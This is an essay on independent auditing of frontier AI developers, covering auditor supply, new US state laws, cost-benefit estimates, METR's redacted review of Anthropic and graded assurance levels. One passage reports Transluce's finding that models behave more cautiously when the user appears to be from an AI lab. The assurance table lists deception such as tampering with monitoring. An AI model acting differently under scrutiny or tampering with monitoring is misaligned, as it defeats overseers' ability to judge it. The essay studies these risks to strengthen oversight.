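METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but money can't produce experienced auditors immediately. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, because it can't audit any role it lacks (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). That requirement would rule out most small audit firms unless they worked together.

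In a July 2026 column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) more bluntly described the work as belonging to "a profession that does not exist". This is somewhat exaggerated, since METR and others already do similar work. But no profession-wide body yet sets the standards or disciplines bad auditors, and the audits Illinois law requires start in January 2028.

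California and Virginia have also begun to build such a profession. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on the California bills, explains the new laws. California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations". Its companion, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

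A register makes it possible to remove a bad auditor, but it doesn't ensure that the others are competent. If California admits almost everyone, registration will be little evidence of competence. If it sets a high standard at once, there may be too few auditors, and those on the register could charge more. Virginia's approach avoids committing to a standard too soon, but leaves less time before the Illinois audits begin.

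Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that oversees US financial auditors, with the power to inspect AI auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation. They also suggest training academic researchers to take part in audits, which could increase the supply of auditors faster than waiting for specialist firms to grow. A small auditor might still refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit it couldn't afford. They recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, but not so much that nobody is liable when an audit goes wrong.

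### How much harm an audit prevents

The 20 per cent is much less certain than the $2 million, because no study has measured how much harm audits of AI companies prevent. An audit prevents harm only if it finds a problem, the company corrects it, and the correction works. If an auditor finds half of the serious problems, the company corrects 80 per cent of those, and each correction halves the expected harm, the audit prevents 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20 per cent. If the company corrects only a quarter of what the auditor finds, the figure falls to about 6 per cent and the break-even line rises from $10 million to $32 million.

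The level of risk that triggers an audit should be much higher if the audit has no consequences than if a regulator follows it up. In platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, auditors have criticised the companies that pay them, but the audits have not shown how much harm this has prevented.

METR's work with Anthropic is the best recent evidence on whether deep access helps an outsider find things. It was voluntary and wasn't an audit under any law. METR mainly studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster research could produce dangerous capabilities before safeguards are ready. Its staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

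In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and an acknowledgement that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". No outsider could have learned this from the public report.

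METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. This range is wide even though METR had eleven weeks and unusual access to study the question, and the probability of a catastrophe is harder to estimate than the speed of progress.

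METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An auditor who checked only the conclusion about overall risk would have missed this possible crossing.

The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence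 it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a faster way to train models could increase the risk that the assessment was meant to examine. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial position, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish. An earlier METR exercise needed much less secrecy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to study the risks of AI agents used inside the companies. Apart from exceptions that METR noted, they redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November question was closer to the companies' trade secrets, which may explain the difference.

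Cotra argued in September that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could learn from it, independent scientists could challenge the conclusions, and readers could tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. Heavy redaction removes most of these benefits, though the company can still act on the findings.

A regulator could act too if it received the full report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public receives a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. In November, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. Giving regulators a legal right to read such reports would be simpler, but Illinois gives its officials only a redacted copy.

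Access also doesn't make an evaluator independent. Anthropic has promised METR "employee-like access", and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who work alongside staff and drink with them on Fridays will find it harder to criticise them. He also thinks that auditors need access to people more than access to documents, so keeping them out of the building would make their work worse.

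Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

METR's record is better than this criticism would predict. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risks of automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a weak staff survey. In November, METR questioned Anthropic's public wording about the speed of its research. But these findings were embarrassing at most, so they don't show what METR would do if a finding could delay an important release and Anthropic could respond by ending METR's access. A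 law that guaranteed the auditor's access would remove that threat.

The model can also behave differently for an auditor. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who the user appeared to be, even when the task stayed the same. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An auditor who tests a model at its developer's offices may therefore see more cautious behaviour than other users do. Chiodo recommends sampling the model's behaviour when nothing indicates that it is under scrutiny. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that reading random conversations would reveal new problems before they cause harm.

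### Matching the depth of the audit to the risk

A single "audit" duty hides large differences in what auditors can find. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", based on how much access the auditor has and how far the auditor relies on the company's word:

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months and reads a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, or practices that differ from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
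| 2, moderate | Spends months testing systems in more depth, reading internal records and interviewing staff | Problems outside the areas sampled, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Has access for years to all models, with authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Verifies continuously, with several teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

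They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, such as those within about three months of the best systems. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. Even level 1 is more than most laws require, but a clean level 1 audit would mean only that the auditor found no obvious problem in the system it examined.

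Grading the audits also changes the cost-benefit rule, because each step up has to justify its extra cost. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that a limited audit costs $500,000 and prevents 10 per cent of the expected loss, a moderate one costs $2 million and prevents 20 per cent, and a high one costs $5 million and prevents 30 per cent. The limited audit is worthwhile when the expected loss is above $5 million. Moving up to a moderate audit costs another $1.5 million and prevents another 10 per cent, so it is worthwhile only above $15 million. Moving from moderate to high costs another $3 million for the same 10 per cent, so it is worthwhile only above $30 million.

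A company with an expected loss of $10 million would therefore need only a limited audit, which would gain $500,000, while a moderate one would just break even. A graded law would be cheaper for companies near the bottom of the risk scale and more demanding for the most dangerous. Mistakes about risk would also do less damage, because a company whose risk the regulator underestimated might still get a limited audit instead of none.

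The Illinois law doesn't assign a level. Its audits go beyond level 1 in some respects, but it doesn't clearly entitle auditors to the interviews and testing that level 2 involves. Two developers could both comply with audits of very different depth. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its level, so that readers know how much the auditor had to take on trust.
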